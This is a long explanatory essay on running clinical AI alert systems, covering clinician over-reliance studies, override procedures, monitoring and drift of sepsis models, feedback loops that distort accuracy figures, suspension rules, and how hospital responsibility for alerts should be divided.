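Clinicians who write down their own opinion before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers at once, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely revised their diagnosis and were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step took no more time overall, but it seems to have made the radiologists more stubborn as well as more independent.

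A trial with a language model had a better result. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 US physicians to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on difficult cases and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using ordinary resources scored 75%. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. However, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on that part of the test. Seeing it early helped because the AI was usually right, and might not help with a weaker model.

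In the trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, and its supposedly independent analysis then seems to have leaned towards those answers. If so, its agreement was less useful as a second opinion. A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as an input has a similar flaw, because clinicians' own decisions influence its alerts.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three methods of making people think before accepting AI advice all failed to reduce bias. The most effective methods of this kind also tend to annoy people most, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

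At fixed times, such as the start of a shift, a ward team can name the patients it is worried about before opening the model's list. Staff cannot do this for an alert that has already interrupted them. The exercise takes a few minutes and preserves a source of warning that does not depend on the software.

### Rehearsing with wrong alerts

The Imperial simulation could be a model for training sessions. It covered six patients in 45 minutes, began with safe advice and explained the deception to participants at the end. A session for ward staff should include a true alert, several false ones, and a patient who gets worse while the score stays low. One person should play a colleague who urges the wrong decision. Afterwards, trainers can show each participant which errors they made and what they could have checked.

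The Imperial study measured how physicians behaved and did not test whether taking part improved their later decisions. Rehearsal could also backfire. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which trust collapsed after people saw a system make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. Trainers should therefore tell clinicians that the cases were chosen for teaching and that the mix differs from the ward's.

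Such sessions can also test a product before launch. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a randomised simulation of deliberately difficult consultations to test whether the copilot improved diagnosis and whether it led to over-reliance. A hospital could do the same with its own staff and alerts, and change an alert's message if many staff make the same mistake.

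### Feedback on past decisions

People can't learn when to trust a system if they never find out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, only ten of which had included feedback on the correct answer. It compared each human-AI team with the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better. When people received explanations but no feedback, the teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse (plausible range 0.11 to 0.48). When people received both, the teams did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is compatible with no benefit.

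None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Feedback is also harder to give in a hospital than in a laboratory, because an alert that helped prevent an emergency looks like a false alarm in the record. If a doctor overrides an alert and the patient recovers, the doctor may have been right or just lucky.

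Someone therefore has to read the charts. Each month, a unit could review ten alerts, some that staff followed and some that they overrode, along with any deterioration that came without an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking at decisions that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The same record would suit a ward. The reviewer should judge each decision on what staff could have known at the time, and tell them about good overrides as well as bad ones.

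### Working without the system

The model will sometimes break down, so hospitals should have staff practise working without it. Practising on past cases is safer than hiding live alerts to keep staff sharp, which would be hard to justify once the hospital believes that the alerts help patients. A trainer can show a group the vital signs and notes of several past patients, hour by hour, and ask whom they would see first and when they would call for help. The group then sees what happened and when the model would have sent an alert.

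Neither colonoscopy study tested a drill, so the case for these drills rests on common sense and the unsettled colonoscopy evidence. But the drills require few resources, and they teach new staff to recognise deterioration, which is worth doing whether or not skills fade.

### A procedure for overriding an alert

This procedure is for the hypothetical surgical ward described earlier, where staff must assess a patient at the bedside within 20 minutes of an alert. The times are starting points for the hospital to test. Nobody should override an alert without seeing the patient, unless the patient is on comfort care and should not have triggered one.

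1. See the patient. Count the breathing rate for a full minute, repeat the pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and temperature, and check whether the patient is newly confused or hard to wake. Ask the patient, the bedside nurse and any relative present what has changed.
2. Look for the reason behind the score. It may come from an old measurement, a typing mistake, a loose sensor or a long-standing illness. Check whether a blood test is missing, and whether the patient has had a recent operation or treatment that could hide or imitate an infection.
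3. Decide whether the explanation covers everything. A mistyped breathing rate explains a high score only if the patient also looks well. If one abnormal sign remains unexplained, the patient needs a doctor's review.
4. Tell the bedside nurse about every override. Tell the treating doctor if the decision means leaving out a step that the protocol requires. A junior clinician who wants to leave out such a step should ask a senior one first. If any member of the team still wants a review, the patient gets one.
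5. Write down the time, the findings, the reason, who knows, and the time of the next check.
6. Reassess within an hour, and again before the system's six-hour silence ends. Any new abnormal sign cancels the override at once.

A complete note can be short: "15:10, seen. Breathing 16 on recount, 26 was a typing error. Alert, warm, no new pain. Nurse and Dr Lee told. Recheck 16:00."

The last step matters because the model gives no second warning for six hours after the first. In the case of the 71-year-old woman with the leaking bowel, if the doctor who saw her at 15:50 had put the fever down to the operation, the doctor would have had to record that reason and check her again by 16:50. A faster pulse or more pain at that point would have shown that the operation alone did not explain her condition.

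Clinicians may object that having to write up every override punishes them for correct judgement. The doctor in the worked example overrode 88 alerts and was right about 85 of them. At two minutes a note, the doctor would spend nearly three hours on paperwork to record three mistakes. If following an alert required no note, a tired doctor would also have a reason to order antibiotics just to avoid writing one.

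The objection is sound if the hospital asks for notes only on overrides. It should ask for the same brief record after every assessment, whether staff follow the alert or override it. Staff can complete most of the record by choosing from a short list, such as "measurement error", "known condition" or "already treated", and adding the time of the next check. At 15 seconds each, 125 records would take about half an hour. Staff would write a fuller note only when they leave out a required step or when colleagues disagree.

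Managers should not rank clinicians by override rate or use it in appraisals, since the rate depends mostly on how many alerts are wrong. But the hospital still needs a record of why clinicians override alerts. Without one, a reviewer cannot tell an alert that a nurse considered and rejected from one that nobody saw, and the next doctor on duty will not know why the patient went untreated. If staff don't have even 15 seconds per alert to record a reason, the unit is getting too many alerts.

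## Watching the system after launch and knowing when to switch it off

A model that passed its local tests can get worse within months, because the patients, the laboratory methods and the software around it keep changing. A hospital can catch much of this drift by counting a few things every week. But the most obvious measure, the share of alerts that prove right, becomes hard to interpret once staff start acting on the alerts.

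### What to count and which charts to read

The system's log supplies most of the weekly figures:

- alerts per patient-day, which stay comparable when the hospital fills or empties
- the time from each alert to a bedside assessment, and the share of alerts that never got one
- PPV per alert, using the silent test's definition of a true alert
- deteriorations that no alert preceded
- scores calculated with an important measurement missing or out of date.

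Someone should also read the chart after every death, cardiac arrest or unplanned move to intensive care that followed an unanswered alert or no alert at all, because the counts can't show what went wrong.

A single ward produces too few alerts for weekly figures to mean much. The 30-bed surgical ward gets 14 a week, of which one or two may be true, so its PPV could double or fall to zero by chance. The example below therefore combines ten such wards in an invented hospital, with 300 patients and usually 140 alerts a week. A software update has renamed the breathing-rate field on some wards, so the model no longer receives breathing rates from them. The table shows what would happen if nobody repaired the fault for two weeks.

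| | Usual week | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with no breathing rate | 3% | 27% | 29% |
| Alerts | 140 | 104 | 98 |
| Alerts per 100 patient-days | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| PPV per alert | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Deteriorations with no alert | 9 of 20 | 13 of 21 | 13 of 19 |
| Median minutes to assessment | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Under limits set in advance, the hospital investigates the same day if an important measurement is missing from more than 10% of scores, and within two working days if weekly alerts fall outside 105 to 175, which is 25% either side of normal. The missing breathing rates exceed the first limit on the first day, and the 104 alerts fall below the second at the end of the first week. The outcome figures take much longer to reveal the problem. PPV hardly changes, and chance alone would produce 13 or more unalerted deteriorations out of 21 in about one week in eleven.

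Ward staff are unlikely to complain about a drop in alerts, because it makes their shift quieter, so the alert limits need a minimum as well as a maximum.

### Why performance drifts

In the best-known case, alerts from Epic's sepsis model increased when COVID-19 changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of inpatients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

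Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that can't fully explain the rise. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only others had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to only 14%. The study did not check the alerts' accuracy, so many of the extra ones may have been correct. They still took up time and called for a response designed for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

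Changes in laboratory methods are easier to miss. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to choose patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new testing kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Its monitoring system detected the shift in results in mid-2023. Without a correction, risk estimates for about 1% of patients would have been wrong by more than one percentage point after 18 months. The error was small because the test had little weight in the model. A notice from the laboratory would have been quicker than any statistical check, so departments should tell the model's owners before they change a test, a form or a code.

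A change in diagnostic coding can distort the evaluation without changing the alerts. If a hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes and its coders start recording sepsis more often, the model's PPV will rise even though the patients and their care have not changed.

Software updates can alter the scores even when the trained model stays the same. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) lists data interfaces, thresholds and the code that prepares the inputs among the possible causes. The log should store the software version with every score, so that staff can check whether a sudden change in scores coincided with an update.

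Measurements can also go out of date even when the data feed is working. Noori and colleagues logged 114 days of scores from BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours of a score, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Apparently, the model had learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk because doctors test the patients they are worried about. Its developers had checked for this problem before launch and found only a minor effect, but they had left out the periods when lactate or blood pressure values were missing.

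The same log showed that about 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the unit stopped sending them those alarms.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The deterioration model's AUROC was 0.82 before launch, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. The sepsis model's was 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, worsened sooner. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slope fell from about 1 to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards for the deterioration model, and from about 1 to 0.86 and then 0.69 for the sepsis model.

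The decline tracked missing and late data much more closely than changes in patient demographics. Kopanitsa therefore recommends watching the data first, because it can take up to two weeks to establish who had sepsis. This is sensible, but the study doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline, since any two things that worsen over the same months will appear related. Both models also came to overestimate risk, which is what an evaluation would show if staff were acting on the alerts and preventing some of the predicted events.

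### How a successful model spoils its own figures

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock without early treatment. In a silent test, the model flags 125 patients, including 30 of the 50. After launch, staff treat everyone the model flags, and treatment prevents shock in 20 of those 30. These 20 patients have an alert but no shock on record, so the evaluation counts their alerts as false.

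| | Silent test | After launch | If the model had broken instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, went into shock | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged, no shock | 95 | 115 | 115 |
| Not flagged, went into shock | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All patients with shock | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| PPV by patient | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 33% | 20% |

The model is as good as it was, but its PPV has fallen by two-thirds. If treatment had prevented shock in 27 of the 30, the PPV would be only 2%. The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model appears to decline, an effect Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019).

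The last column shows a model that has really failed and now catches only 10 of the 50, with no benefit from treatment. Its PPV is also 8%, so PPV can't distinguish success from failure. The number of patients who go into shock without an alert is more informative, because it stays at 20 after a success and doubles to 40 after a failure. A hospital should check that number and the total before blaming the model, and allow for changes in how ill its patients are.

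Retraining on the new data can harm patients. In those data, only 8% of patients with the flagged pattern went into shock, because staff treated them. A retrained model will therefore estimate the pattern's risk at a third of what it is without treatment. If the hospital's alert threshold is a 10% risk, these patients will no longer trigger an alert, and the 20 preventable cases will return.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity when they held its sensitivity at 90%. The damage also spread between models. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if developers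 built it after a kidney-injury model had already been influencing care. These figures depend on the assumed effects of treatment, which hospitals rarely know, and no method of updating worked in every case. Vaid wants hospitals to keep track of every patient whose care a prediction influenced, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

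A model's accuracy figures can look good after launch even when its predictions harm patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over from failing lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, and after retraining on such cases the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival.

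van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when this happens. In their simplified setting, if a hospital begins treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a fall in AUROC means the treatment helped and a rise means it did harm. They also prove that a model whose calibration is perfect both before and after launch has changed no decision that mattered.

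This is a problem for Kopanitsa's proposal to make stable calibration a main safety goal. The proof assumes that either everyone or no one received the treatment before launch. That is seldom true on a ward, where doctors already treat many sick patients without an alert. But the proof does show that a hospital should investigate a change in calibration before concluding that the model has failed.

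### Three ways to get a fair measurement

A hospital can withhold alerts for a random sample of flagged patients, which *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) calls a hold-out set. Nobody acts on these patients' scores, so their outcomes show how accurate the model is and provide retraining data unaffected by its alerts.

The objection to withholding alerts is that some patients will come to harm. In the example above, estimating a PPV of 24% to within eight percentage points would require withholding alerts for about 110 patients. About 26 of them would go into shock, and alerts would have prevented about 18 of those cases.

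The defence of silent testing also applies here, and it likewise weakens as evidence of benefit grows. Supporters can add that these patients are spared any needless antibiotics, and that retraining on spoiled data could harm many more patients later. Withholding alerts only from patients just above the threshold would probably put fewer at risk, but it would provide no information about the sickest patients.

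The second method models the treatment to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which uses the sepsis model TREWS as its example, considers evaluating only the patients who received standard care. But those are often the patients who looked well to the doctor, so the alerts would seem less accurate than they are. Statisticians can correct for this by giving some patients more weight. If doctors treated three of every four patients with a certain set of vital signs, the untreated one counts as four. This method doesn't withhold alerts from any patient, but it works only if the record contains everything that influenced the doctor, who may have treated someone for looking grey and clammy without writing that down.

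The third method is for clinicians to read the charts. They can see that a flagged patient had a serious infection even if antibiotics prevented shock. Wong and colleagues, who tested version 2 of Epic's model, acknowledge that their automated definition of sepsis agrees imperfectly with physicians' review, which is the accepted standard. Reviewers can't know whether a patient would have got worse without treatment, though, and seeing the alert may sway them unless someone hides it. Reviewing 40 alerts at 15 minutes a chart takes ten hours. For a PPV of 24%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so it will reveal only large changes.

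For most hospitals, monthly chart review is the best routine check, because it needs no statistician and withholds nothing from patients. Random withholding suits the launch of a new or retrained model, when the hospital knows least about the model's benefit. Treatment models are better left to research groups with detailed data.

### When to retune, suspend or retire

A hospital should write down its limits before launch and name someone who can suspend the system at any hour. The limits below are starting points for the invented 300-bed hospital.

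| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 105 or more than 175 alerts in a week | Investigate within two working days |
| More than 20% of alerts with no bedside assessment in 20 minutes, two weeks running | Raise the threshold or add staff |
| PPV by chart review below half the launch figure for three months | Find the cause, retune and test silently |
| An important measurement missing from more than 10% of scores, with no repair by the end of the shift | Suspend alerts on the affected wards |
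| Scores attached to the wrong patients, or alerts reaching nobody | Suspend at once |
| After retuning, no better than NEWS2 in a yearly comparison by chart review | Retire the model |

The comparison with NEWS2 depends on chart review because treatment prompted by the model's alerts would bias recorded outcomes against the model. Staff complaints should also trigger an investigation, as they did at Michigan.

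Checks on retrained versions can be automated. *AEGIS* (2026), tested on public sepsis data, rejects any version with a sensitivity below 0.65 on a fixed set of patients. It refers any other version to clinicians if its sensitivity is below 0.66 or its specificity is below 0.60. Using the same patients each time stops the standard from slipping. But the two sensitivity limits are too close together to be useful. If 200 of the test patients had sepsis, the limits would be only two detected cases apart.

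*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of software for examining tissue samples, recommends finding the cause of a problem before retraining and keeping a plan for returning to the previous version. It also advises retesting a suspended system before switching it back on, if the change warrants a retest. The same advice makes sense on a ward, because hurried retraining could build the effects of treatment into the model.

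### When the system is down

When the system fails or is suspended, the main danger is that staff take the lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well. The screen should show when each score was calculated and remove old scores. Once the software warns a ward that scores have stopped, staff follow a written routine.

1. The charge nurse tells everyone on the shift that the alerts are off, and repeats it at handover.
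2. Nurses calculate NEWS2 by hand with each set of vital signs. They start with patients whose last score was high, those who have recently had surgery or left intensive care, and anyone a colleague is worried about.
3. The response nurse visits or phones each ward at fixed times instead of waiting for pages. Between rounds, ward staff phone for help themselves when a patient reaches one of the usual NEWS2 trigger levels.
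4. If the whole electronic record is down, nurses chart on paper with the time of each measurement, and the laboratory phones through urgent results.
5. When the system returns, staff enter the paper readings with their original times. The software holds back alerts for each patient until it has a fresh set of vital signs, so old readings don't set off a burst of pages. Until then, staff continue with NEWS2.

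After an outage, the hospital should review any patient who got worse during it. If the system were down for about 29 hours, as Sepsis Watch was in its pilot, the invented hospital would miss about 24 alerts, two or three of them true. It can reduce the risk by scheduling updates for weekday mornings, when more staff are on duty and the people who maintain the software are at work.

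## Assigning responsibility inside the hospital

A rule for suspending a model works only if a particular person is responsible for applying it. At least six parties affect what happens after an alert, from the company that wrote the software to the nurse who receives the alert, and each can blame another when a patient is harmed. A fair division of responsibility holds each party accountable only for what it can change.

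### Who can answer for what

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for the model's stated purpose, its known weaknesses and the testing of its updates. It makes hospitals responsible for purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and responding to incidents, and clinicians for interpreting the output for each patient. Vendors may accept less responsibility than this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that manufacturers often disclaim legal exposure that the clinician on the ward still carries.

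The middle group of duties should be assigned to specific people and committees within the hospital. The executive who buys the model controls the money, so if the hospital pays for software but not for a nurse to respond, that executive should answer for the alerts nobody had time to see. The committee that approves the model decides whether the local test results are good enough and sets the threshold. It should include nurses who will receive the alerts. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he had staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer pushed back.

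A committee can't deal with a fault at two in the morning, so the model also needs a named owner who reads the weekly figures and can suspend the alerts. The owner needs a deputy and good written notes. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, participants described how much unwritten knowledge a hospital loses when the people who maintain a system leave.

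The unit's senior doctor and nurse write the response rule, which specifies who goes to the patient, how soon, and what treatment follows. The rule determines whether an alert is a reason to examine the patient or an instruction to treat. The clinician who receives the alert is responsible for examining the patient, making a decision and recording it, but not for the threshold, the staffing or the quality of the model.

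Many people in health care would assign more responsibility to the clinician. Most of the clinicians, managers and developers interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, agreed that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for patients' outcomes, but they disagreed about how much developers and hospitals should share. A doctor can accept responsibility for treating a patient without also being responsible for a threshold that a committee chose.

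### One sepsis alert, duty by duty

The table shows who does what for one sepsis alert on the wards of the invented 300-bed hospital. A response nurse there must examine the patient within 20 minutes.

| Duty | Who does it | Who can stop it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model's purpose, inputs and weaknesses, and announce updates | Vendor | Model owner, by refusing an update | Approval committee |
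| Pay for the software and enough response nurses | Chief medical officer | Hospital board | Committee and ward leaders |
| Set the threshold and approve the launch | Approval committee | Chief medical officer or chief nurse | Every ward that gets alerts |
| Check the weekly figures and suspend alerts when necessary | Model owner, or the deputy on call | Nobody, but the committee decides when to restart | Wards, committee and vendor |
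| Write the response rule and its exceptions | Ward's lead doctor and lead nurse | Approval committee | Ward staff and response nurses |
| Examine the patient | Response nurse | Nobody, unless the patient is on comfort care | Bedside nurse |
| Decide on antibiotics and fluids | Treating doctor | Critical-care doctor on duty | Bedside nurse and patient |
| Give the treatment | Bedside nurse | The same nurse, by pausing and phoning the doctor | Treating doctor and charge nurse |
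| Review harmful or unanswered alerts | Model owner and a clinician from another ward | Nobody | Staff involved, committee, and patient or family |

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after an alert goes unanswered for two hours. If the alert was never sent, the model owner has to explain why no check caught the fault. If the response nurse was busy with three other patients, the chief medical officer has to explain the staffing. If the nurse saw the alert and ignored it, the nurse has to explain why. The system's log should show which of these happened, so reviewers don't have to start with the person who was closest to the patient.

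The model's owner can suspend the alerts without the committee's approval, but only the committee can restart them. Suspension returns the ward to NEWS2, which staff know how to use, whereas a faulty model can mislead them for weeks. Staff also miss some true alerts during a suspension, so the owner should have to justify it to the committee afterwards.

The table includes patients and families because they have an interest in knowing who decided. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who answers for an important AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it, and get a remedy if it caused avoidable harm.

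### The nurse who refused to give fluids

Adam Hart is a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. According to Scientific American, he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

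Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the routine large infusion of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports a different ending, saying the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. If so, the dispute was more about dose and speed than about whether to give fluids. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the case as incident 1374, with no exact date and an unknown developer.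 Neither news account reports whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared.

The alert may have been right, since a patient can have sepsis and still be harmed by the standard dose of fluid. The error was in the protocol, which assigned the same treatment to every alert, so a more accurate model would not have solved Hart's problem.

The warning became an order in two steps. The people who wrote the protocol had decided in advance, without seeing this patient, that a flag should lead to fluids. The charge nurse then told one nurse to follow it. Nobody before Hart had considered what the fluid would do to this woman, yet everyone had a defence. The vendor had supplied only a warning, the protocol's writers could assume that staff would use their judgement, and the charge nurse had followed the rule.

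Hospitals have good reason to attach treatment to alerts, because it lets nurses begin before a doctor is free. The American Hospital Association's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* describes a hospital that combined the triage software KATE with a nurse-led protocol. Its compliance with SEP-1 rose from 54% to 90%. The case study promotes KATE, and compliance measures whether staff gave the listed treatment, not whether patients did better. Pressure to raise compliance may also make a hospital less tolerant of a nurse who wants an exception to the protocol.

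Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Hart had time to notice the catheter and knew enough medicine to see the danger, but he had no recognised authority to challenge the instruction and couldn't prescribe an alternative. His refusal stopped the fluids, but the woman still needed treatment for her blood pressure, and she got it because a physician happened to be within earshot.

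For Hart to have had real standing to refuse, the hospital would have needed rules like these before the shift began:

- The protocol lists patients, such as those on dialysis or with heart failure, for whom a doctor must decide on fluids.
- A nurse who gives a reason based on the patient's condition can pause the disputed treatment while other care continues.
- The charge nurse can't overrule the objection, and has to call a named doctor who must answer within five minutes.
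- Managers don't discipline a nurse for an objection made in good faith, even if the doctor disagrees with it.
- The objection goes to the protocol's authors, who decide whether to add an exception.

The time limit matters because most patients in septic shock do need fluids quickly, and a mistaken objection could hurt one of them.

### The case against relying on the clinician

Most hospitals would describe Hart as the clinician in the loop, the person whose review keeps a wrong output from harming a patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that this arrangement is shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They imagine a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. A doctor who overrides it must document and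 justify the decision, and takes the blame for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

Some argue that reviewing an output takes time, information and authority, which clinicians at the bedside often lack. On this view, clinicians will miss errors but still give the final approval, which makes them answerable for a system they don't control. Each of these premises is true in only some hospitals.

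When alerts are frequent, staff have little time for each one. Five seconds is too short to review a pop-up alert. The San Diego nurses saw few COMPOSER alerts and had time to answer nearly all of them. The hospital controls how much time staff have through its alert threshold and staffing, so a lack of time is a reason to change those before blaming anyone for a careless response.

Cutting the number of alerts makes it harder for bedside staff to notice that a model has deteriorated. A nurse who gets 20 alerts a year, of which 10% are right, sees two true ones. If the model deteriorates until only 5% are right, the nurse sees one, and can't tell the difference. Staff do notice some failures, as the Michigan nurses did when alerts surged during the pandemic. But it took a study to show how many cases version 1 of Epic's sepsis model missed. Only someone with the combined figures can judge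 the model as a whole, though bedside staff can judge whether an alert fits a patient.

The authority to override an alert depends on rank. A senior physician can usually dismiss one, but a nurse may need permission. MeriTalk reports that Senator Ed Markey spoke at a US Senate hearing of nurses who can't override the software's recommendations without a superior's approval. Those nurses are "in the loop" but can't change the decision on their own.

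Clinicians with the time and authority to review a model's output still catch only some of its errors, and the physicians in the Imperial College simulation also rejected some safe advice. Review does not protect patients whom a sepsis model misses, because there is no alert to review.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who's really in the loop?* that human oversight provides more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum”* compared it to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie". The comparison fits a hospital that skips local testing because a doctor will check each alert, but it is less fair to one that has tested the model, limited its alerts and given someone time to respond.

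### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the nurses behind Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to the law. They argue that a clinician who must approve a recommendation can draw legal liability away from everyone who designed, bought or installed the software.

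Lawton and colleagues describe a doctor who can accept the software's advice or replace it, but can't question it or see how it was produced. England's health service requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues add that vendors have a reason to keep a human in that position, because selling software as support for a clinician is cheaper and quicker than getting approval for a system that diagnoses. Besides the legal risk, clinicians involved in an error can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and find it harder to learn from the event if nobody can explain the software's part in it.

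Their comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for ward alerts. They point out that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver no time to react. A nurse with 20 minutes to examine a patient has a real chance to correct a false alert. The comparison fits Hart's situation better, because the alert came with a treatment and an instruction to give it immediately.

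Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that informs a decision without recommending one, for example by predicting the results of each treatment. An alert that reports a fast breathing rate and prompts a nurse to examine the patient is close to this. By the same reasoning, a hospital that lets the alert start fluids automatically moves its staff back towards being "liability sinks", who are held responsible for the software's errors. Whether courts hold clinicians liable in such cases is a separate question.

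### What a clinician at the bedside knows

Critics of human oversight can underrate the information that clinicians have and models lack. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers a question. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser Permanente nurse, said a patient can look unwell before anything shows in the laboratory results or on the monitor.

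Hart's case supports this only in part. He learned about the dialysis by looking at the woman, but hospital records often list kidney failure too. If hers did, a simple rule could have withheld the instruction to give fluids. Staff shouldn't have to supply information at the bedside that the software could have looked up.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) challenges the clinician's role. On complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, so human review may sometimes make the result worse. This is compatible with Obermeyer's point because the tasks test only reasoning, whereas on a ward somebody first has to notice the catheter, the confusion or the grey skin.

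Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides oversight into what a regulator can do centrally, what each hospital must do locally, and what only the clinician with the patient can do. He argues that too much has fallen to the clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that, for now, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants medical AI that can work without constant oversight, and wants evaluators to test it on that basis.

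The first remedy suits sepsis alerts well because the clinician examines the patient and decides on treatment, while the owner and the committee judge the model. The second is a long way off for these systems because most of their alerts are still false, and treating every flagged patient without an examination would give many people drugs they didn't need.

### What nurses ask for and how hospitals answer

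Nurses' unions want a right to override software without punishment, a say before hospitals install it, and enough staff to respond to it. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and accuses employers of wanting machines to overrule nurses. New York City nurses rallied outside City Hall in November 2025 and told the council's hospitals committee that wealthy private systems were spending on AI while their units remained understaffed.

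Nurses also protested outside Kaiser Permanente, which uses Advance Alert Monitor. The company replied that its AI tools don't make medical decisions, and it has estimated that the system saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media. Its nurses' complaint, including Mitchell's estimate that half the alerts are false, doesn't contradict that figure, because a programme can save lives overall and still send staff to many patients who don't need them. A study of flagged patients wouldn't measure any resulting harm to other patients.

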